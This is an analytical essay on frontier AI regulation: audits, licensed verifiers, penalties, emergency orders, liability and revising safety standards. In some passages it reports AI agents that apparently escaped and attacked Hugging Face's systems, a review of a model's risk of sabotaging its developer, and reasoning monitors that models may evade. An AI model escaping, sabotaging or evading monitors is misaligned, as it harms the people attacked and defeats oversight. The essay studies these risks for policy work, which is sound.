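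The FRONTIER Act gives these jobs to different people. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, every large developer would hire an auditor each year to report whether it had "substantially complied" with its framework and how well its internal controls work. Only the largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate. A company that had spent $9 billion on AI over three years would therefore have an auditor, but no outsider would have a duty to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

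An audit needs less expertise than an assessment of adequacy, but it needs clear promises to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found few such promises. The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%.

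| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance within the company | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and their plans for loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. A company that adopted the best practice from each of its competitors would have scored 54% overall, so immature science was not the cause of much of the shortfall.

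The benchmark behind the percentages is demanding, since nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies had written rather than what they did, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. But the wording matters a great deal for an audit. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development. An auditor can't find a breach of that promise, because a company that considers a pause and decides against it has kept its word.

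### Who does the checking

| Who checks | Who chooses and pays them | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | They know the model best | Their employer wants to release it |
| Paid auditor | The developer | Cheap and quick to arrange | Wants the developer to hire it again |
| Licensed verifier | The developer, from a government-approved list | Can lose its licence for poor work | Few qualified organisations exist |
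| Government examiner | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Can use classified information | Hard to recruit, and open to political pressure |

To keep auditors honest, the FRONTIER Act bans financial ties between them and the developer, as well as payment that depends on the result. It doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the next year. Anthropic's June framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying them from a common fund.

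An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports these ideas. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the existing system, auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and told them that their measurements might be checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. The method will be harder to apply to frontier AI, because a second inspector can remeasure smoke from a chimney, but two honest inspectors may disagree about whether a safety plan is adequate.

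METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing so far to an outside assessment of adequacy. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's report on the risks from automated AI research, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how its model was used, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. An audit of compliance would not have found these problems, because Anthropic had not broken a promise.

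Outsiders can check these reviews only in part. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says Anthropic's report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and the survey, and that METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave it out. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep this evidence private, since details of its research methods would help competitors, but readers can't check whether it supports the report's claims. These reviews also depend on the developer's good faith. METR said the practices used in an earlier pilot would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

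The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by giving licensed verifiers a legal right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could read the full assessment on request. The public would get a redacted version, and only officials could challenge a redaction as too broad.

### Private verifiers or government examiners

Fathom, an advocacy group that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. Competition could have that effect if developers wanted the most rigorous verifier, but a developer that wants to release a model is more likely to prefer one that is quick and agreeable. Under the Act, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the developer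 had ignored its advice. That gives verifiers a real incentive to be careful, but one might collect fees for years before anyone discovered its mistake.

Khan questions whether private verifiers are necessary. The US government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud computing services because there are too many services for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government examiners could start sooner and wouldn't depend on the companies for business. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants, and the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a model and test it. The July FRONTIER bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment from a verifier, but doesn't give the Under Secretary the right to demand access to a model and test it.

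Government examiners are also at risk of capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. As Khan points out, few people outside the frontier developers have the necessary expertise, so an agency would have to hire from those companies, and many of its staff would expect to go back. Requiring examiners to wait before joining a company they have examined would help, but it would also make recruitment harder. With so few developers, the best arrangement is probably a small government team that examines all of them and hires private specialists for particular tests. The team could then compare developers' methods, which a verifier working for a single client cannot easily do.

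Khan also worries that audits and evaluations could act as a tollbooth for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. The fees should be bearable under the FRONTIER Act. Even if an audit cost $5 million a year, it would add only 1.5% to the costs of a company that had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. Delay is a bigger concern. A company that grew into the top tier would have 90 days to retain a verifier, and if the few licensed ones were busy with larger clients, it could break the law through no fault of its own. Congress could suspend the deadline until a verifier was available, or let government examiners take the verifier's place.

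Audits and assessments also miss what people hide, so employees are an important source of information. SB 53 protects workers who report serious dangers or violations, according to the National Law Review. The July FRONTIER bill would let anyone report a safety incident confidentially, but it contains no protection against retaliation.

### California's case against OpenAI

California appears not to have imposed any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Its main action against a frontier developer relies on older laws. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16.

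On its title page, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models for testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it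 has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports on the incident.

The choice of law makes sense because SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. A public nuisance claim lets the state argue that the testing itself was dangerous, whereas SB 53 mostly covers whether the company followed its framework and described it truthfully. But a judge with no special expertise may have to decide, months after the event, how a developer should contain its models. A court order would also bind only OpenAI. If its competitors test models in similar conditions, as OpenAI implied in its reply, they could continue until Bonta sued them too.

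### Fines and what they deter

The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The US Attorney General could sue for them, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive developers' reports. A federal case would put a state's case on hold, and a binding federal settlement, even a lenient one, could end the state's case.

These fines are large for most companies but small for frontier developers. Anthropic spent about $110 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a developer earned an extra $300 million by skipping the last month of testing that its framework required and releasing a model 30 days early. If a court treated this as one violation lasting 30 days, the maximum fine would be $30 million. If the government had a 50% chance of finding out, the fine would need to be at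 least $600 million to make skipping the testing unprofitable. Anthropic's framework would increase penalties for repeated violations and for companies with higher worldwide revenue, which would bring fines closer to that amount. A daily fine of $1 million would take over four years to reach the EU's maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

A court could also order the developer to comply, and ignoring a court order is much riskier than paying a fine. But such an order is useful only if the law contains the right duty, which the July bill lacks. Each verifier would report whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". After a negative verdict, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire a verifier,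 give it access or file these reports, but not for having inadequate precautions. A developer could therefore receive two negative verdicts, report both truthfully and owe nothing. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office likewise calls acceptable mitigation the "benchmark" for assessments, not a duty.

The licensing rules could cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the penalty clause doesn't mention those rules. A duty to carry out a verifier's recommendations within a fixed time, or to persuade the Under Secretary that the recommendations were wrong, would close this gap.

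### Emergency orders

Without such a duty, the government's main way to act on a negative verdict is an emergency order. If a verifier decided that a model's inadequate precautions posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company.

How often the Secretary could stop a model depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. Read literally, these definitions mean that a model with a material chance of causing a disaster next year poses a present risk today, so the Secretary could stop almost any model that failed its assessment. A judge might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require that the disaster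 be close. Congress should say which it means, because the first reading gives the Secretary something close to a licensing power, and the second could leave dangerous models on the market until it was too late to prevent a disaster.

The first order would normally be provisional, and the Secretary would issue it only after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days, or seven days after the decision if that came sooner. To keep the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making new findings. Breaking either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone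 who deliberately broke one could face up to ten years in prison. An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, so it could delay the developer's next generation of models.

This procedure is much fairer than the letter that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June. The developer would see the evidence, Congress would be notified within three days, and the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. But except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. Fable was unavailable for 19 days. Under the Act, a Secretary could impose a restriction that long and lift it without a court considering whether it was justified.

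That leaves room for political abuse. The Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement, and could appoint the officer who runs the hearing. An administration that disliked a company could cost it 45 days of sales. Supporters of the delay can reasonably say that a judge should not put a dangerous model back on the market after a hurried look at classified evidence. Congress could meet that concern by letting a court review the order after ten days and keeping the restriction in place until the court ruled.

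Officials can also abuse the power by not using it. A president might protect a friendly company, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. State attorneys general could still sue for fines but could not issue an emergency order. Publishing a summary of every referral from a verifier, along with the Secretary's response, would at least make favouritism visible.

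### The June proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal oversight in June 2026 but disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. OpenAI's blueprint, which Khan reproduces in full, would eventually require developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI before release. CAISI would test each model and recommend changes but could not block its release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harm. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

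This avoids giving one official control over what the public can use. Publicity may also be enough for many problems, because few companies would want to explain why they had ignored a government warning about their product. Khan objects that publicity fails for the worst problems, since neither it nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. Granting automatic permission when CAISI misses a deadline adds to the problem. If CAISI could test four models in a quarter and developers submitted six, two would be released untested, and this would happen in the busiest periods, when capabilities might be advancing fastest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. It would need a firm end date, or an underfunded agency could delay every model indefinitely.

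Anthropic wants the government to have some way to block or deter dangerous models, and offers a set of options. An agency could act on any of these grounds:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

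The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court for these remedies, require it to treat equally capable models alike, and bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

The ban on the agency acting on its own assessment would be the strongest protection against a vindictive official, but it could also stop an official with good evidence. Suppose an evaluator cleared a model, and a classified government test then showed that the model could design a dangerous pathogen. The agency could challenge the evaluator's qualifications or access, but if both were sound, it would have no grounds to act. A better combination might let the agency rely on its own tests if it first persuaded a court. In a real emergency, it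 could use another of Anthropic's options and impose a restriction immediately, which would expire after a set period unless the court upheld it.

### How a standard changes a lawsuit

A safety standard also affects lawsuits for damages against a developer. In most US states, a plaintiff can prove negligence by showing that the defendant broke a safety law, as long as the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect people like the plaintiff. In the classic example, *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself. Some states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence.

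Suppose a law required developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons, a developer skipped the test, and terrorists then used its model in an attack. The legislature would already have decided that a careful company runs the test, so the victims would not need to persuade a jury of that. They would still have to show that the test would have revealed the danger and led the developer to prevent the attack. If the developer's only violation had been renewing its registration late, that violation would not help the victims, because registration isn't meant to stop attacks.

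Laws like SB 53 complicate this because they require each developer to follow its own framework. If breaking any promise in the framework proved negligence, companies would have another reason to write vague promises. Congress could reduce the problem by making a breach of the federal minimum proof of negligence, and a breach of a stricter promise only evidence of it.

Obeying a standard usually doesn't protect a defendant from liability, because courts treat most safety laws as minimums. A jury can still find that a reasonable company would have done more. Kolstad and colleagues argue that the government can set a minimum below the ideal level of care when liability also applies. But if compliance were a complete defence, a company would have no reason to go beyond the minimum, and the government would have to set it higher.

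Sometimes, however, federal law bars the claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag, and she argued that Honda was negligent not to install one. The federal restraint rule deliberately phased in automatic protection and let manufacturers choose between airbags and other devices. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a state-law duty to install airbags would obstruct that plan. It barred her claim even though the auto-safety statute said that meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law.

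*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The FDA had approved the drug's warning label, and the manufacturer argued that this barred her claim. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. The Court treated federal approval as a minimum that state law could exceed.

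The FRONTIER Act looks more like *Wyeth*. Its framework rules would be minimums that developers could always exceed, and section 9 preserves generally applicable state laws. But *Geier* shows that such a clause may not be enough to preserve a lawsuit. If the Under Secretary let developers choose between two kinds of safeguard and explained that the country needed experience with both, a developer could argue that no jury may hold it liable for choosing the weaker one. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court limited this defence to cases where preserving the choice was an important aim of the regulation. The Under Secretary could prevent most of these disputes by stating in each rule whether it is meant to limit lawsuits.

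The Act does protect one group, licensed verifiers, from lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue a verifier for carelessness. They would have to prove deliberate misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and even then a verifier that had followed the rules would be protected. Without some protection, few organisations would take the job, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But full immunity for carelessness is more than they need. Capping damages at a multiple of the verifier's fees would limit the financial risk and still give it a reason to be careful.

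### Should certified developers be safe from lawsuits?

Some proposals would protect the developers themselves. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), Dean Ball suggested that the government license private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from damages suits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues.

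The offer would give companies a strong reason to accept outside scrutiny without a law forcing them to. They would also not have to guess what a jury might demand years later. Schwartzstein and Shleifer make a similar argument for reducing the liability of firms that comply with safety standards.

Anthropic rejects any such safe harbor. Its framework says that complying with a federal law should not give a developer immunity, or even a presumption that it was careful. In its blueprint, OpenAI opposes only "blanket" safe harbors, which leaves room for partial ones. As Khan notes, the blueprint doesn't say whether compliance would count as evidence of due care.

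A safe harbor would weaken deterrence most where liability works best, which is for harms that developers can afford to pay for. Suppose a certified developer could spend $10 million on an extra safeguard that would cut the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by a customer from 5% to 2%. The safeguard would prevent $30 million in expected harm. A developer that had to pay for the attack would buy the safeguard, but one that was immune would not. For a $500 billion disaster, the loss of deterrence would be smaller, because no developer could pay for most of the harm anyway.

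The case for a safe harbor therefore depends on how reliably certification would lead developers to take safeguards like this one. For now, the frameworks are vague, the methods are immature, and few organisations are qualified to apply them. Developers would also press harder for lenient verifiers if certification protected them from lawsuits. If Congress combined Ball's idea with the FRONTIER Act's immunity for verifiers, victims of a misused model might be able to sue only the criminal who misused it.

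A weaker version could keep much of the benefit by protecting certified developers from punitive damages but not from paying for the harm itself. A developer could lose this protection if it had hidden something from its verifier. Developers would have a reason to seek certification and to be candid during it, and they would still have to pay if their negligence caused a certified model to hurt someone.

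## Keeping the standard current

A requirement may do little for safety by the time a regulator has written it and won the first penalty case. Someone has to notice when that happens and have a legal way to change the requirement.

### How a requirement goes out of date

A rule that lists the abilities developers must test for will miss any new dangerous ability that nobody expected. Restricting an ability on one company's servers also prevents less harm once anyone can download an open-weight model that has it. A regulator can detect both kinds of change by running the same capability tests on each new model, tracking how quickly open-weight models catch up, and looking for incidents that no requirement covers.

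A required safeguard can also stop working. Suppose a rule makes developers use software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. The software helps only while models write their plans in words it can follow. The regulator would see the problem if hired attackers began to get past the software more often, or in days instead of weeks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists reasoning that has become harder for people to read as an example of what developers should report. Such reports could warn the regulator earlier.

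Finally, engineers may invent something better that the rule prohibits. US car standards required separate high and low headlight beams, which ruled out headlights that dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle an oncoming driver. Europeans could already buy these when Toyota asked NHTSA to allow them in 2013. NHTSA changed the rule in 2022, after Congress ordered it to. Regulators could not have learned the benefit from American crash data, because no American car had these headlights. Better evidence comes from companies' requests for exemptions and from places where the new method is legal.

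### Ways to revise it

| Tool | Speed | Legal limit in the US | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Slow, because each change needs its own rulemaking | A court can order a late review but not dictate the result | Groups that can supply evidence or afford to sue |
| Expiry date | Ends the old requirement on a fixed day but doesn't supply a new one | Congress or the agency has to act again | Whoever would benefit from a lapse |
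| Duty that a new capability triggers | Immediate | The rule must define the trigger in advance | Whoever runs the test |
| Changeable annex | Weeks or months, if the statute provides a short procedure | Without one, changing the annex takes a full rulemaking | The agency's technical staff |
| Agency guidance | Days or weeks | Companies may ignore it | Companies that officials consult informally |
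| Outside technical standard | Depends on the standards body, then on the agency | A rule covers only the edition it names | Members of the standards committee |

The Clean Air Act is a long-running test of scheduled review. Since 1977 it has required the EPA to review its limits on common air pollutants at least every five years, starting by the end of 1980. The EPA has often been late. After setting a new ozone limit in 1979, it completed reviews in 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015 and 2020, and only two of the five were on time. It left its 1978 limit for lead unchanged for 30 years. But outsiders can enforce the schedule, because the Act lets members of the public sue over a missed review. In 2004 an environmental group and people who had lived near a Missouri lead smelter sued over the lead limit. A court gave the EPA a deadline, and in 2008 the agency cut the limit by 90%.

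An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, but they may still fail to act. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began requiring high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorism, under a law that Congress had to keep renewing. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the Senate did not act in time and the requirements lapsed. Expiry dates are therefore safer for details than for basic duties. For example, the requirement to use a particular test for a danger could expire after two years, while the duty to test for that danger continued.

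Triggers avoid delay because the law already contains the response. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes combining them with gradual adjustment. Recent trends would set the ordinary level of control, which would tighten at once if a model crossed a danger threshold that officials had declared in advance. Triggers work only for dangers that somebody foresaw, so Mehta also calls for a yearly review of what developers must report and an emergency procedure for adding new kinds of risk.

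In US law an appendix to a rule is part of the rule, so moving details to an annex does not by itself make them easier to change. Congress has to provide a shorter procedure, as it did for illegal drugs. If a new drug poses an imminent hazard, the government can ban it temporarily by order after 30 days' notice. The ban lasts two years, and can be extended for a third, while officials complete the normal process. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), partly because the statute specified what officials had to consider.

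### Why a US rule can't adopt the latest edition automatically

Federal rules often require companies to follow a technical standard from a private body, such as an engineering society's boiler code. Such a rule covers only the edition the agency named and the Office of the Federal Register approved. When the private body publishes a new edition, the old one stays binding until the agency amends its rule. This is one reason OSHA still enforces industry standards from around 1970.

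Automatic adoption would give the public no chance to comment on the new text, and companies might not know which version bound them. It would also let a private committee make federal law. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let a majority of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest.

Congress shortened the delay for toys with a 2008 law that made the toy-safety standard of ASTM International, a private standards body, mandatory. When ASTM revises the standard, the new edition becomes binding after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission decides within 90 days that the revision doesn't improve safety. An AI statute could treat methods for testing models the same way. A public body would keep the final decision, as in the FCC case, and developers would have six months to prepare. But seats on the standards committee would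 become more valuable, and companies that can spare engineers for years of meetings would probably fill most of them.

### When every model passes the test

Suppose a 2027 rule lists 1,000 known tricks for getting a model to help with biological weapons, and lets a developer release a model only if it resists at least 990 of them. The test is useful at first, because three of the first six models fail and their developers improve the safeguards. A year later, every new model resists at least 998, because developers have trained their models on the same tricks. Users then discover a new trick that works 15% of the time, and every model is vulnerable to it despite complying with the rule. The regulator wants to replace the list with a test in which experts invent new attacks for each model.

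If the rule names the test, the regulator has to amend the rule to require a better test. That might take 15 months: three to gather evidence, two to draft the change, six for the two White House reviews, one for comments and three to answer them. A developer that releases a model every five months would release three in that time. Until the amendment took effect, the regulator could promise not to penalise developers who switched to the better test, but it could not require them to switch.

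If the test is in an annex that the regulator can change on 30 days' notice, fixing it might take five months: three to gather evidence, one for drafting and one for notice. Only one model would be released under the old test. Outside experts would have much less time to object if the new test were flawed, so the change should be temporary until the regulator has held a full comment period.

If the rule requires only "current best practice", nobody has to amend it. A careful developer would change its tests as soon as it heard about the new trick, but a less careful one could argue that most of its competitors still use the old list, which makes the list current practice. The regulator could publish guidance recommending tests with fresh attacks. In an enforcement case, though, it would have to prove that such tests had become best practice, and each side would bring its own expert, as the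 court predicted in *LabMD*. Some companies could therefore update their tests on the first day and others years later.

The three approaches work better together. The rule could state the purpose, which is to find out whether attackers using current methods can get dangerous help from the model. An annex could list tests the regulator accepts, each with an expiry date. A developer could use a different test if it showed that the test was at least as demanding. When the list of tricks expired, the basic duty would remain and developers would still know which tests were acceptable.

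### Revision duties in current laws and proposals

Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Under Secretary would review the rules on safety frameworks at least once a year and update them as necessary. The U.S. House text requires the Under Secretary to publish the result of each review of the coverage threshold, which can only raise the threshold, but not the result of the yearly framework review. The Under Secretary could therefore decide against any changes to the framework rules without explaining why. Any change would go through notice and comment again, so a change identified in one yearly review might not be final before the next began. The bill has no expiry date, and unlike the Clean Air Act, it has no clause that lets the public sue over a late review.

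The bill responds faster for the very largest developers. If a verifier concludes from new information or emerging capabilities that its earlier approval is no longer valid, it must report this within seven days. An organisation that applies for a verifier's licence must explain how its methods will keep pace with technology, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete. Revocation may be too severe to use, because if all the verifiers relied on the same outdated test, nobody would be left to do the assessments. A power to order new methods by a certain date would be more practical.

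California's SB 53 requires each large developer to review its own framework every year. The law doesn't prescribe particular standards for what companies disclose, as the California Assembly analysis pointed out, so it contains few technical details that could go out of date. Its definitions are more likely to become outdated. According to the text in AGORA, the state technology department's yearly advice has to address only the three definitions that determine who is covered. The definition of a critical safety incident, which probably let OpenAI avoid reporting the Hugging Face break-in, is not one of them. The department could address it anyway, but nobody has a duty to review it.

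The EU Code has more triggers for review than either. A company that signs it must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for example because a safeguard has weakened or a similar model has had a serious incident. The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next year. The company must also update its report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, and whenever new developments seriously undermine its earlier tests. In the example above, the new trick would probably oblige the company to redo its assessment even though its model still passed the old test.

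Updating the Code itself is harder. The experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the AI Office should coordinate updates at least every two years. The first would be due in summer 2027, after only a year of enforcement. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says the rules become enforceable for older models only in August 2027. The drafters also warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow frontier developments and asked for a special unit to do so.

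The Commission could strengthen the Code, but this might make it slower to change. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* quotes a provision of the AI Act that lets the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU through a formal act. Officials might then have to repeat the procedure each time they revised the Code.

Under ARI's proposal, the government would keep updating its minimum standards, using its examiners' findings from each round to help set the next minimum. Suppose two of five developers have outside experts attack each model for two weeks before release, and examiners find that these attacks expose flaws the companies' own tests missed. The regulator could then require all five to do the same, or require four weeks if the research supported it. Examiners' findings matter because a published commitment shows only what a company says it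 does, not whether the practice works.

The regulator could add new areas of risk but not remove those in the statute. ARI doesn't say how long each cycle should last, which matters when abilities change within months. It does offer two ways to respond between cycles. Developers would report every quarter, and within four business days of any major change, on how far they had automated their own research. In an emergency, the government could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

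The whole regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That gives Congress a chance to reconsider the basic design, but nine years is far too long to wait to update the details. Nine years before this proposal, OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model.

### Stability, speed and the companies that know most

Developers have good reasons to want requirements to stay the same for a while. A trial comparing 400 novices who use a model with 400 who don't takes months to organise, and if the regulator changes the required design halfway through, the developer pays for the trial twice. Changing tests also makes it harder to tell whether models are becoming more dangerous, because a score of 40% on the new test may mean the same as 70% on the old one. Running both tests on the same few models before retiring the old one would cheaply show how the scores correspond.

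How quickly a regulator should update the standard depends on what the developer has to change. A developer can add a set of test questions within weeks, but moving model weights to a more secure data centre might take a year or more. The regulator could therefore update tests twice a year and give long notice of changes to physical security, while keeping a faster procedure for emergencies.

Frequent revision also increases the influence of the companies with the most staff and information. If a useful response to each proposed revision takes 500 hours of expert work, four proposals a year would occupy roughly one full-time employee. A frontier developer could easily spare that person, but a university group or small nonprofit might have to give up other work. Developers also have test results that nobody else has seen. If a company knows that a required test has become too easy, it has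 little reason to say so while its own models pass.

Mehta cites the Basel agreements on bank safety as a precedent for repeated revision, but they also illustrate this danger. The first agreement, in 1988, used simple risk categories to set how much capital a bank needed to absorb losses. The second, in 2004, let large banks use their own risk models. When US regulators tried the new method on 26 banks, the median bank's required capital fell by 26%. Regulators tightened the rules after the 2008 crisis, and in 2017 they agreed that a bank's own models could not reduce its requirement below 72.5% of the standard method's figure.

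A limit of that kind would restrain AI developers too, but only if the regulator had its own evidence. The regulator could require developers to hand over unfavourable as well as favourable test results, publish as much of the evidence as security allows, and pay independent experts to comment. Revising the rule less often would not remove the developers' advantage, since they would also have the most influence over a rule that stayed in force for ten years.

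### Learning from incidents

An incident report is most useful for revising a standard if it shows whether the developer followed the rules. If the developer skipped a required test and a disaster followed, the regulator may need better enforcement, but if the developer did everything the rules required, the rules probably need to change. To tell these cases apart, the regulator has to know which safeguards were in place, which one failed and why.

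The EU Code requires most of this. A company's final report must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis, any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and related patterns such as near misses. SB 53 requires only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The FRONTIER bill's list is similarly short, but the Under Secretary could add to it by rule. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

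Near misses matter because disasters are too rare to learn from. If five developers each went two years without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 a year per developer at the 95% confidence level, or three incidents every two years across all five. Near misses happen more often and can expose the same weaknesses. NASA has collected reports of them from US aviation since 1976 through a confidential system. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation generally avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to come forward. A rise in reports does not necessarily mean that risk has increased, since developers may have become better at noticing problems.

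Both US texts require officials to publish a yearly report of anonymized, combined information about incidents. California's first report is due to the legislature and the governor by January 1, 2027. The Under Secretary's first would be due to Congress and the president by January 1, 2028. If the Act took effect in March 2027 and the reporting channel opened on the last permitted day, that report would cover only about four months of incidents. Because there are so few developers, removing details that identify a company may also remove details that explain what went wrong, so independent experts may need confidential access to the full incident reports.

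Neither text requires anyone to use the incidents when revising the rules. Aviation links accidents to rule changes more closely. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and recommends changes, and the transport secretary must answer each recommendation within 90 days. Congress could similarly give the Under Secretary 90 days after each serious AI incident to state whether complying with any existing requirement would have prevented it and, if not, to propose a change.
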